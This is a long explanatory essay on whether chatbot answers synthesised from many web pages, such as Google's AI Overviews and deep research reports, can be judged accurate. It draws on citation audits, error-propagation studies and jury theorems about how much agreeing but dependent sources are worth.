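# Whether a chatbot's answer can be judged accurate when no one person can check all its sources

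## How a chatbot builds an answer from many web pages

A synthesised answer is a text that a chatbot composes by combining material from several sources. The most widely seen examples are Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the Overviews' medical content, these summaries are now the first result that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see. The longest examples come from deep research systems, chatbot modes that run many searches, read many pages and write a long report with citations. Such a report may draw on more pages than its reader or any expert will ever open, so it is unclear whether anyone can judge it accurate.

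A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false. One sentence often contains several. For example, "the drug reached the market in 2017 and costs $900 a month" contains two. Studies that split answers into the smallest such statements call them atomic claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) extracted 98,020 atomic claims from 7,491 overviews, or about 13 each. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines a citation as a web address, bibliographic reference or attributed snippet meant to support a claim. A page supports a claim if it states or implies it.

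### From question to cited text

AWS's *Web Search*, the manual for a search tool from Amazon's cloud business, describes the simplest version of this process. A language model turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A web index returns the title, address and a short excerpt of each matching page. The model then writes an answer from the excerpts, with links to the pages, or searches again if the results are inadequate. Even this simple process can introduce errors, because an excerpt may omit a qualification that appears in the next sentence of the page.

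Deep research systems go through more stages before they write an answer, starting with refining the question. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, one model in ChatGPT asks the user about goals and constraints, and a model then rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt before the research model starts work. OpenAI says on its help pages that the user can also review and edit the research plan. If the rewritten prompt distorts the question and the user does not notice, the system will produce a well-sourced answer to a different question.

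Next the system divides the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that hands parts of the question to sub-agents, which search at the same time. (An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, in a loop.) A complex question may need more than ten sub-agents. Early versions often divided the work badly. When the lead agent told its sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The resulting gaps are hard to spot because every sentence in a report can match its source even when the report omits part of the subject.

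Each sub-agent then runs searches, opens pages and looks for relevant passages. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently picked content farms, sites built to rank highly in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Instructions about source quality helped. Google's choices are hard to predict from outside. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Text can also be lost after a page is retrieved. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MS-Agent, an open-source deep research system, feeds at most 50,000 characters of any page to the model that summarises it, so the summary misses anything further down a long page.

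The sub-agents condense their findings into notes, and a writer model, often the lead agent or "orchestrator", turns the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this process to a game of telephone. They examined how the three open-source systems at the top of a public ranking handled 20 research questions. They sampled sentences from the notes, summaries and reports, and compared each sentence with the material its stage had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if that material did not support it or if citations had been lost or misplaced. For excerpts copied from a page, they checked only whether the full page supported the excerpt.

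| Share of sampled output with a mistake | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Copying from or summarising a single page rarely caused serious errors. These mostly arose when a model merged several pages. Merging may not be the only cause, because AI-Q and MS-Agent ran their early stages on weaker models than their orchestrators, and TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout. The percentages are also rough, because a language model assigned the labels, which matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences. The study did not cover commercial systems, which may do better or worse.

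The merged text contained four kinds of mistakes. A model may write something that its input does not support, which researchers call a hallucination. It may rely on a note that never had a source. It may drop a citation, as AI-Q's orchestrator did when it paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and left out the link. Or it may keep too few citations. For example, the same orchestrator cited one survey for figures on central banks' reserve portfolios that came from a different World Bank document. A claim with a missing or incomplete citation may still be true, but a reader who follows the links will not find it.

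Errors also pass from one stage to the next. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose with the orchestrator, and nearly all the rest came from the researchers' notes. Hirsch and colleagues traced one invented claim from a search summary through the researcher's note and into the report. Each later stage reproduced the claim accurately, so checking those stages against their own inputs would have found no error. Shortening the chain helped somewhat. When the orchestrator received raw excerpts instead of the researchers' notes, the share of sentences needing citations that had adequate ones rose from 64.5% to 69.7% over 50 questions.

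The last step adds the links. In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent receives the report and the documents and finds where links belong. A link added this way shows that a page matches the sentence, but the sentence may not have come from that page. The address can also be false. Rao and colleagues tested links supplied by ten commercial models and deep research systems, all from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The most likely explanation is that most of those pages never existed, although the archive is incomplete.

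### Pages consulted, pages cited and the time to read them

The links in a finished answer usually cover only some of the pages the model consulted. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes inline citations, which show only the most relevant references, from a separate list of every address the model consulted. That list is often longer than the set of citations. A reader who opens every citation may therefore miss some of what went into the answer. A page that contradicted the answer, and that the model did not use, may appear only on the longer list.

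Xu and colleagues counted a median of 8 references across 7,583 AI Overviews, with a range from 1 to 32; overviews on health had a median of 11. Deep research reports cite many more pages. On a set of 100 research questions, Rao and colleagues counted about 113 cited addresses per question for Google's system and 41 for OpenAI's, compared with 3 to 24 for ordinary chatbots with web search. These counts cover only the pages cited, and information about how many pages the systems consult comes mainly from the companies themselves. OpenAI writes of "hundreds of sources", and Google advertises that its Deep Research feature can browse up to hundreds of websites.

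A rough calculation turns these counts into hours. Suppose that a report draws on 200 pages, that a page runs to 1,500 words and that a person reads 240 words a minute. All three figures are assumptions, chosen as plausible round numbers. Then:

200 × 1,500 = 300,000 words, and 300,000 ÷ 240 = 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours.

On the same assumptions, reading the eight pages behind a typical AI Overview takes 50 minutes, and reading the 113 pages that Google's deep research system cites takes nearly 12 hours. Someone who skims for the relevant passages will be faster but may miss the qualifications. The 21 hours cover only reading, not matching each claim to a passage or judging whether each page is reliable. According to OpenAI's guide, a deep research request can take tens of minutes, so checking the answer would take many times longer than producing it.

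### Four obstacles to checking

The number of sources in one answer is the most obvious obstacle to checking it, but in some ways the least serious. A determined reader could get through them in twenty-one hours, about half a working week. Several readers could divide the sources between them, but then none of them would have seen all the evidence.

An AI Overview is short enough for one person to check in an hour or so, but Google produces far too many for one person to check them all. Jacob Montgomery, a political scientist who co-wrote the audit, says in his university's account of it (WashU, 2026) that Google is writing answers "for billions of searches". If each of Google's 2.5 billion users saw one overview a month, all of them different, and each check took the 50 minutes of reading, the work would occupy some 13 million people full time. Many overviews must be near duplicates, which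 would lower that figure, but many users see more than one a month, which would raise it. *Does the Citation Matter?* notes that users rarely compare an overview with its sources.

Some answers call for several kinds of expertise. A sample request in OpenAI's guide to web search asks for the economic impact of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, on health systems around the world, and tells the model to prefer peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports. To judge the result, a person would have to weigh clinical trials, read company accounts and know how different countries pay for medicines. Extra time does not remove this difficulty, because an endocrinologist can read every page of an earnings report and still miss what an accountant would see immediately.

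Finally, cited pages can change or disappear, and the same question can produce different answers. WashU points out that weather forecasts and school closings may have changed between the time Google wrote an overview and the time the researchers saved the cited page. In the sample of Rao and colleagues, 6.6% of the links from OpenAI's deep research system led to pages that no longer loaded, though archived copies showed that they had once existed. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from one run to the next even with identical prompts, and that one agent might search three sources where another searches ten. A careful check of one user's answer may therefore be of little help in judging the answer another user gets to the same question the next day.

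A full log of the run would help here, but logs are often not public, at least in the neighbouring field of systems that carry out AI research. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### The sceptical argument

These obstacles lend force to an argument that nobody is entitled to call certain synthesised answers accurate:

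1. Only someone who has checked an answer against its sources can judge it accurate.
2. For some answers, nobody can do this.
3. So nobody can judge those answers accurate.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. To "judge" an answer accurate here means to be justified in believing that it is accurate, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The conclusion therefore leaves open the possibility that every claim in a report is true and every citation sound, even if nobody is justified in saying so.

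The premise that judging an answer requires checking it fits how developers and researchers talk about citations. OpenAI writes on its help pages that it supplies them "so you can verify the information", and Montgomery concludes from his audit that readers "still need to check what they're told". The premise is much stronger than this practical advice, because checking an answer may be wise even if it is not the only way to become justified in believing it. The premise is also demanding whatever the answer's length. If it holds, most people who read an AI Overview with eight sources are in no position to judge it accurate either, because they have not opened the links.

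The claim that no one can check some answers could mean two things. It could mean that checking them is impossible for any one person. In that case, 200 pages are not enough to put an answer beyond checking, and the claim has to rest on answers whose evidence spans too many specialisms for one person to understand or comes from pages that no longer exist. It could also mean that no one can check them within the time and money the answer is worth, which is already true of many deep research reports. The number of answers in circulation doesn't support the claim in either sense, since one person could check any single overview in a morning. It shows only that most answers will go unchecked, which is a weaker claim.

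## What "accurate" can mean for a synthesised answer

The sceptical argument leaves "accurate" undefined, and people apply at least three standards when they use the word. The standard of truth requires each claim in the answer to be true. The standard of support requires the page cited for each claim to support that claim. The standard of fairness requires the answer as a whole to represent the available evidence fairly, so that a reader who then studied that evidence would not have to give up any important belief they had formed from the answer.

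The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes an overview that falls short on all three. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day, so the claim is false. Google linked to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. At best, one passage on the Wikipedia page supports the answer and another contradicts it. An answer that was fair even to those three pages would have mentioned the conflict.

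Each standard calls for a different check. To test support, a reader compares a claim with the cited page. To test truth, the reader may have to look beyond the cited pages, because they may be wrong. To test fairness, the reader also has to find out what the answer left out, which depends on whether the available evidence means the pages cited, all the pages the system opened, or everything published on the question. An answer may represent its eight cited pages fairly and still misrepresent the literature from which a search engine picked them.

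The premise that only someone who has checked an answer against its sources can judge it accurate fits best when "accurate" means supported by those sources, and less well when it means true. Checking a claim against its source does not show that the source is right, and a reader who has seen the Gleaner's report can judge the Marley overview wrong without opening any of its links.

### Where the standards come apart

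A claim can be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it. For example, Xu and colleagues found that overviews on the weather take temperatures and wind speeds from Google's own data feeds but cite public forecast pages, which may give different figures by the time anyone checks.

A chatbot may also have good evidence for a claim without citing it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared chatbots' claims with all the pages their searches had returned. When a claim matched any page, it was usually the one cited beside it. A substantial share of claims matched only a page cited elsewhere in the answer, and some matched only pages that the chatbot had found but never cited. Claims that matched no page may have come from the model's training and can be true, but they were less factual on average, so a matching page is some evidence that a claim is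 true. Among claims that matched a page, whether that page was cited beside them made little difference to their factuality. ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factuality when the page cited beside them supported them and 3.33 when only an uncited page did.

A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is wrong, and checking the claim against that source won't reveal the error. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that placed him first in a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. According to the Miami Herald, a day later Google listed him first among half a dozen technology journalists known for competitive eating, and cited his win.

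Other sources were accurate when written but are now out of date. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the test by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says that several of them gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A page written before the change would fully support the old figure.

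The hardest failure to spot is an answer that misleads even though every statement in it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test for this called MontageLie, named after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to change their meaning. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy goes out with John. If a summary makes the same statements but puts the outing first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence.

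The test contains 1,303 cases, each built from a summary of a television script or a book. A language model split the summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in the shuffled order. The difficulty depends on the share of all possible pairs of events that are reversed. The easiest versions reverse 80–90% of pairs and the hardest 5–15%, since a small change is harder to notice.

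Zheng and colleagues then tested how often existing evaluation methods scored an honest summary higher than a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%. The best method, in which the model GPT-4o mini read the whole text at once, averaged 64.2%. FactScore, which splits a text into atomic facts and checks each separately, scored 50.5% with the same model. Both versions contain the same facts, so this method could hardly tell them apart.

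Their own method, DoveScore, adds the order of events to the calculation:

score = *α* × (share of events correct) × (order score) + (1 − *α*) × (share of descriptions correct)

Here *α* is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are reversed. Suppose a text contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, and half the pairs of events are in the wrong order. It scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, whereas a method that ignored order would give it 1. Even so, DoveScore averaged only 65.3%. The texts retell fiction, and a language model wrote the misleading versions. The models tested were small or are now old, so current models may do much better. By contrast, FactScore's blind spot comes from checking claims one at a time, so a better model would not remove it.

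MontageLie covers order but not selection, which is probably the more common problem in answers drawn from many pages. Suppose three trials of a drug found a benefit and seven did not. An answer that accurately describes only the three, with a correct link for each, contains only true and supported claims, but it misleads anyone who takes it for a summary of the research. Checking its claims will not reveal the other seven trials, because the answer makes no claim about them.

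An answer can also summarise its sources fairly and still be false, for example if all the published trials happen to support the wrong conclusion.

### What it takes to check a claim

Some claims need only one good page to settle them. Others depend on evidence that no single page contains.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact: "the museum opened in 1986" | One reliable record | One reliable record |
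| A count or ranking: "the island's most visited museum" | A complete list, and a rule for what belongs on it | For a ranking, one higher entry; for a count, one entry missed or wrongly included |
| "There is no record that..." | A search of every place where a record might be | One record |
| "Most experts agree that..." | The views of a representative group of experts | The same |
| An inference that joins two sources | Both sources, and a reason to think that they fit together | Separate evidence against the conclusion |

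Single facts are the easiest to check, though chatbots still get them wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google, when asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. A careful reader of that page could have corrected the mistake.

A page can state a count or ranking without giving readers enough information to check it. If a page describes a museum as the island's most visited, it supports that claim, but whether the claim is true depends on the visitor numbers of every other museum on the island. Even if the page lists all those numbers, the reader still has to know that no museum is missing, which the list alone can't show, and whether botanical gardens count as museums.

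A claim that no record exists is easier to disprove than to prove, because one linked page can refute it, but a page that does not mention an event is seldom evidence that the event never happened. The Miami Herald gives two examples. Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to the organisation's own website, which listed him among 165 inductees. It also told a user there were "no credible reports" of the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, directly above a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding it. An official register comes closest to an exception. If Ma's name had been missing from the Hall of Fame's list, that would have been strong evidence that he was not a member, provided the list was complete and up to date.

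"Most experts agree" is a claim about a group. An expert's article shows what one person thinks, and a professional body's statement shows what its committee adopted. A survey is better evidence, but only to the extent that the people who replied represent the field, and judging that takes knowledge from outside the survey. When a deep research system reads nine experts who agree, a search engine has chosen the sample. Those nine may be the experts who write most, or they may all work for the same institution.

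A conclusion drawn from two sources can be wrong even when both sources are right. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. As TRT Haber reports, Google's Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. Both figures and the subtraction were correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the result covered January to June plus one extra day. Checking each figure against its source would not have revealed the error.

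Models also seem to be less accurate when they have to make inferences. University College London tested 33 models for UNESCO and found that they answered simple questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. Even the strongest models were right only 71–77% of the time when asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim. Accuracy was 33.8% on questions about the combined effect of two climate policies. The correct answers to those questions came from En-ROADS, a climate simulator, so the low score partly measures disagreement with one simulation. But the effects of two policies do not simply add up, so a model that had found a reliable page on each would still have to work out how they interact.

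### An audit of support

Xu and colleagues measured how well cited pages support Google's AI Overviews. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected trending US searches on 19 topics and ran them in a browser with no history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews, a rate of about 14%. For searches phrased as questions, the rate was 64.7%. The researchers saved the text of the cited pages, leaving out social media and video sites because these often block automated visitors.

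A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, extracted the 98,020 atomic claims. It was instructed to replace pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone, and to leave out duplicates, opinions, vague statements and advice. The results therefore do not cover lines such as "do not take this with alcohol", which may be the most important part of an overview about a medicine. Two people checked the claims extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims broke the rules, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six.

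The same model then received each overview's claims with the full text of the cited pages and gave every claim one of five labels. Human annotators checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 98.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page says so directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
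| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it loops round without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the headline figure of 11.0% unsupported. Most of these claims were absent from the cited pages, and such omissions were about 2.6 times as common as contradictions. A reader who opens the links will discover a contradiction, but if they can't find a claim on eight pages, they will not know whether it is false or came from somewhere else.

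WashU describes the 11% as an upper limit for two reasons. Many unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one social media or video page the researchers had not saved. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Live information also distorts some results. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather forecasts change.

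The audit was lenient in other ways, however. It counted vague matches as support, such as a page giving the finishing time of the 2025 Oscars for a claim about when the 2026 ceremony will end. If these did not count as support, the unsupported share would be 15.4%. The audit also accepted support from any page cited in the overview, even if the link beside the claim led elsewhere. The 11% figure is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as a ceiling. It also puts no upper limit on the share of false claims, because the researchers did not test whether the cited pages were right.

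The result also changes when support is measured by overview rather than by claim. Although 89% of claims had support, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. In the median overview, 93.3% of claims were supported. Fewer than half of the claims were supported in 205 overviews, and none were in 64.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources and the share of supported claims are largely independent. They scored websites from 0 to 1, using ratings of news sites by experts and the public. The sites Google cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all first-page results, although the top three results scored slightly higher than the cited sites. The answers still contained unsupported claims. But the paper gives no correlation between source quality and support, and its breakdown by topic suggests a link. The five topics with the best-supported claims (health,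 politics, science, business and hobbies) are among the six with the most credible sources. This may be because Google takes more care over some topics, and the pattern does not show whether source quality and support are linked within a topic. It is safer to conclude that a credible source does not guarantee a faithful summary, as the errors about Yo-Yo Ma and Goldsboro also show.

### A test of truth and support together

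Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI published with their correct answers. Oumi analysed 4,326 searches in October 2025 and did the same in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the system from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the correct answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then compared the overview's claims with the passages Google linked to.

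| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that were ungrounded | 37% | 56% |

An overview is ungrounded if it contains at least one claim its cited sources do not support. Google's answers became more accurate in the sense of being true, but less accurate in the sense of being supported by their sources. Multiplying the figures shows that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40% (Oumi itself gives 39% for Gemini 3). Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, said to the New York Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

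Both measures are narrow. "Correct" covers only the question asked, so an overview that gives the right year and adds three false details still counts as correct. "Supported" covers only the passages that the links highlight, so a claim that matched another paragraph on the same page could count as unsupported. This is probably one reason Oumi found support for only 67% of claims, while Xu and colleagues, who used the full text of the pages, found support for 89%. The studies also used different questions, one drawing on obscure trivia and the other on trending searches.

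Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. According to Oumi, Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two sets. This suggests that errors in the answer key matter little, but it does not address the complaint about realism, because both sets contain the same sort of question. The Decoder adds that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes SimpleQA harder than ordinary searches.

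Google's objections weaken the claim that 9% of all overviews are wrong. They weaken the comparison over time less, because Oumi tested both versions on the same questions, and a flaw in the questions would affect both. The finding that ungrounded answers rose depends more on HallOumi++, which Oumi checked by hand on only a small sample.

The objection about realism counts heavily against one widely repeated figure. The Miami Herald says that Google produces tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and if 9% produced wrong answers, the total would be 51 million. But this is right only if every search produces an overview. If only 13.7% do, as in the audit, the total falls to about 7 million, and then only if people's everyday questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

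The Decoder also points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. A 9% error rate could be higher or lower than the rate for readers who search for themselves.

### Longer reports and newer chatbots

A deep research report has no answer key like SimpleQA's, which gives one correct answer for each question, so researchers have to look for evidence on each statement. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 reports collected from nine commercial systems between August and November 2025. The researchers point out that checking citations shows whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is correct. Their automated checker therefore searched the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not the report cited a source for it. It labelled the statement right if it found support, wrong if it found a contradiction,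 and unknown if it found too little evidence.

Between 59% and 82% of statements were right, depending on the system. In all nine systems, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones. Google's reports contained on average 87 statements that could be checked, of which 67 were right, 4 wrong and 16 unknown. The share of true statements in a typical Google report could therefore be anywhere from 77%, if every unknown statement was false, to 95%, if every one was true. The companies have since replaced several of the models tested, so these scores are out of date. Newer models will probably still show some gap between the two figures, because it comes partly from claims for which the checker could not find evidence either way.

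Newer models are clearly better at avoiding invented academic references. Researchers gave 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, prompts that had exposed weaknesses in older ones. The latest almost never invented references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The analysis has not been peer reviewed. A genuine reference meets only part of the standard of support, since the cited work may not contain the claim.

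In the most recent tests of whole answers, in October 2026, the non-profit group Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions about the American midterm elections to seven chatbots and search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. The figure roughly doubled, to 10.9%, when the researchers also counted misleading claims, which is close to applying the standard of fairness. On the practical details of voting, 13.9% of answers were wrong or out of date. Claude, for example, gave voters in one Michigan district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

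Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the group had run part of the test through an interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The group said a separate comparison with the ordinary website produced similar results. The figures describe what voters might have seen in October, but because NPR does not name most of the model versions, readers cannot tell from them whether models released since September are more accurate than earlier ones.

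Another test from the same campaign produced a far higher figure. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight chatbots, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, a summary of a Japan Times article. The two groups chose different questions and chatbots, and they may have defined errors differently. One group counted only "clear" errors in its lowest figure, while a stricter reader might also count a misquotation or a slightly wrong date. These choices matter more for long answers. If an answer contains 13 claims and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 41%.

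## Whether more sources make an answer more reliable

A reader with no time to check a report's 200 sources may still treat their number as a reason to believe the report. If that is a good reason, it disproves the premise that only someone who has checked an answer against its sources can judge it accurate, because anyone can count links without opening them. Probability theory partly supports this reader, since independent sources that agree are strong evidence even when none is very reliable. But web pages often copy one another, and a long list may include only one source for each claim.

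### Why agreement is evidence

Suppose two strangers each say that a museum opened in 1986. Each gets such dates right 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from nine wrong years, and beforehand all ten years seemed equally likely. The chance that both give the right year is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the chance that both give the same wrong year is 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/9 = 1%. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 49/50, or 98%. Agreement on a specific detail is strong evidence because people who make mistakes independently are unlikely to make the same one. On a yes-or-no question, agreement between the same two strangers would be right only 84% of the time, because there is only one wrong answer to give.

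With more sources, some will disagree, and a reader might go with the majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about majorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly, and that one voter being right does not change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, a larger group (of an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

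Take eleven sources that are each right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is:

C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sources from eleven. A correct majority needs at least six correct sources. The chances of exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven correct sources are 13.2%, 22.0%, 25.7%, 20.0%, 9.3% and 2.0%, so the chance of a correct majority is about 92%. With three such sources the majority would be correct 78% of the time, and with 51 it would be correct more than 99% of the time.

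The result reverses if sources are more often wrong than right, as they may be about a popular misconception. If each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Adding weak sources to a strong one can also do harm, as may happen when a search system fills out its list with content farms. If a source that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

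A chatbot also doesn't count how many pages support each answer, and it may follow one page and ignore ten that disagree. The theorem describes how much a reader could learn by counting the pages, so a chatbot's answer may be less reliable than the theorem implies.

### What dependence does

If fifty websites copy one press release, they count as one source. Their agreement shows only that they copied it, since they would agree even if the press release were false.

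Sources can depend on each other without any copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes may not be statistically independent even when no voter influenced another. Voters may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same faulty method or worked under the same bad conditions. Two historians who have never heard of each other will both get a date wrong if it is wrong in the only surviving register.

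A source that copies a claim still adds evidence if it would have been less likely to repeat the claim had it been false. Suppose a newspaper phones a company before printing anything from its press release, and as a result prints 90% of the true claims it receives but only 30% of the false ones. When the newspaper prints a claim, the odds that the claim is true triple, for example from even odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A website that prints every release it receives leaves the odds unchanged, though its article may look the same to a reader.

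A later jury theorem covers large groups whose members share evidence. It allows for some questions on which the evidence misleads most people, and requires only that voters be competent more often than not. Majorities still become more accurate as the group grows, but instead of approaching certainty, their accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence favors the right answer (plus half the probability that it favors neither answer).

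For example, suppose that on 80% of questions the evidence is good and each source is right 80% of the time, and that on the other 20% the evidence is misleading and each source is right only 20% of the time. One source is then right on 68% of questions. A majority of eleven sources is right on 79%, and adding more sources cannot raise this above 80%. If the eleven sources were fully independent and each right 68% of the time, their majority would be right on 90%. In this example, the first ten extra sources add about 11 percentage points, and the next hundred add about one.

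### How many independent sources a list is worth

Statisticians have a formula for converting a number of dependent sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the sources always err together. The formula comes from the variance of an average of several estimates. If each estimate's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated ones.

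For 50 pages and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50 / 15.7, or about 3.2.

| Pages | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1 |

The effective number of independent sources cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between sources, however long the list. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 50 pages to 200 adds about a tenth of one independent source. Using a more general model in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) also found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can offer tend to be remarkably low, and that the value of each extra source can fall quickly.

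The formula applies to averages, such as the mean of fifty estimates of a city's population, and does not give the chance that a majority is right. It also assumes that the errors are about equally large. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that without this assumption, the formula holds only for errors put on a common scale. Nor does the formula account for a bias that all the sources share. If all fifty estimates are too high because they count the suburbs, their average will also be too high.

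This calculation also treats every page alike. Suppose 49 pages copy one press release and the fiftieth reports a separate investigation. The average correlation is 0.96 and the effective number of sources is 1.04, because almost every pair of pages in the average is a pair of copies. A reader who noticed the copying would count two sources, the press release and the investigation, and give them equal weight.

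*r* is the hardest quantity to estimate. Estimating it requires many questions with known answers and a record of which sources got each one wrong. The figure of 0.3 for web pages is only an illustration, and the true value must differ greatly between topics such as product launches and earthquakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had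 been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

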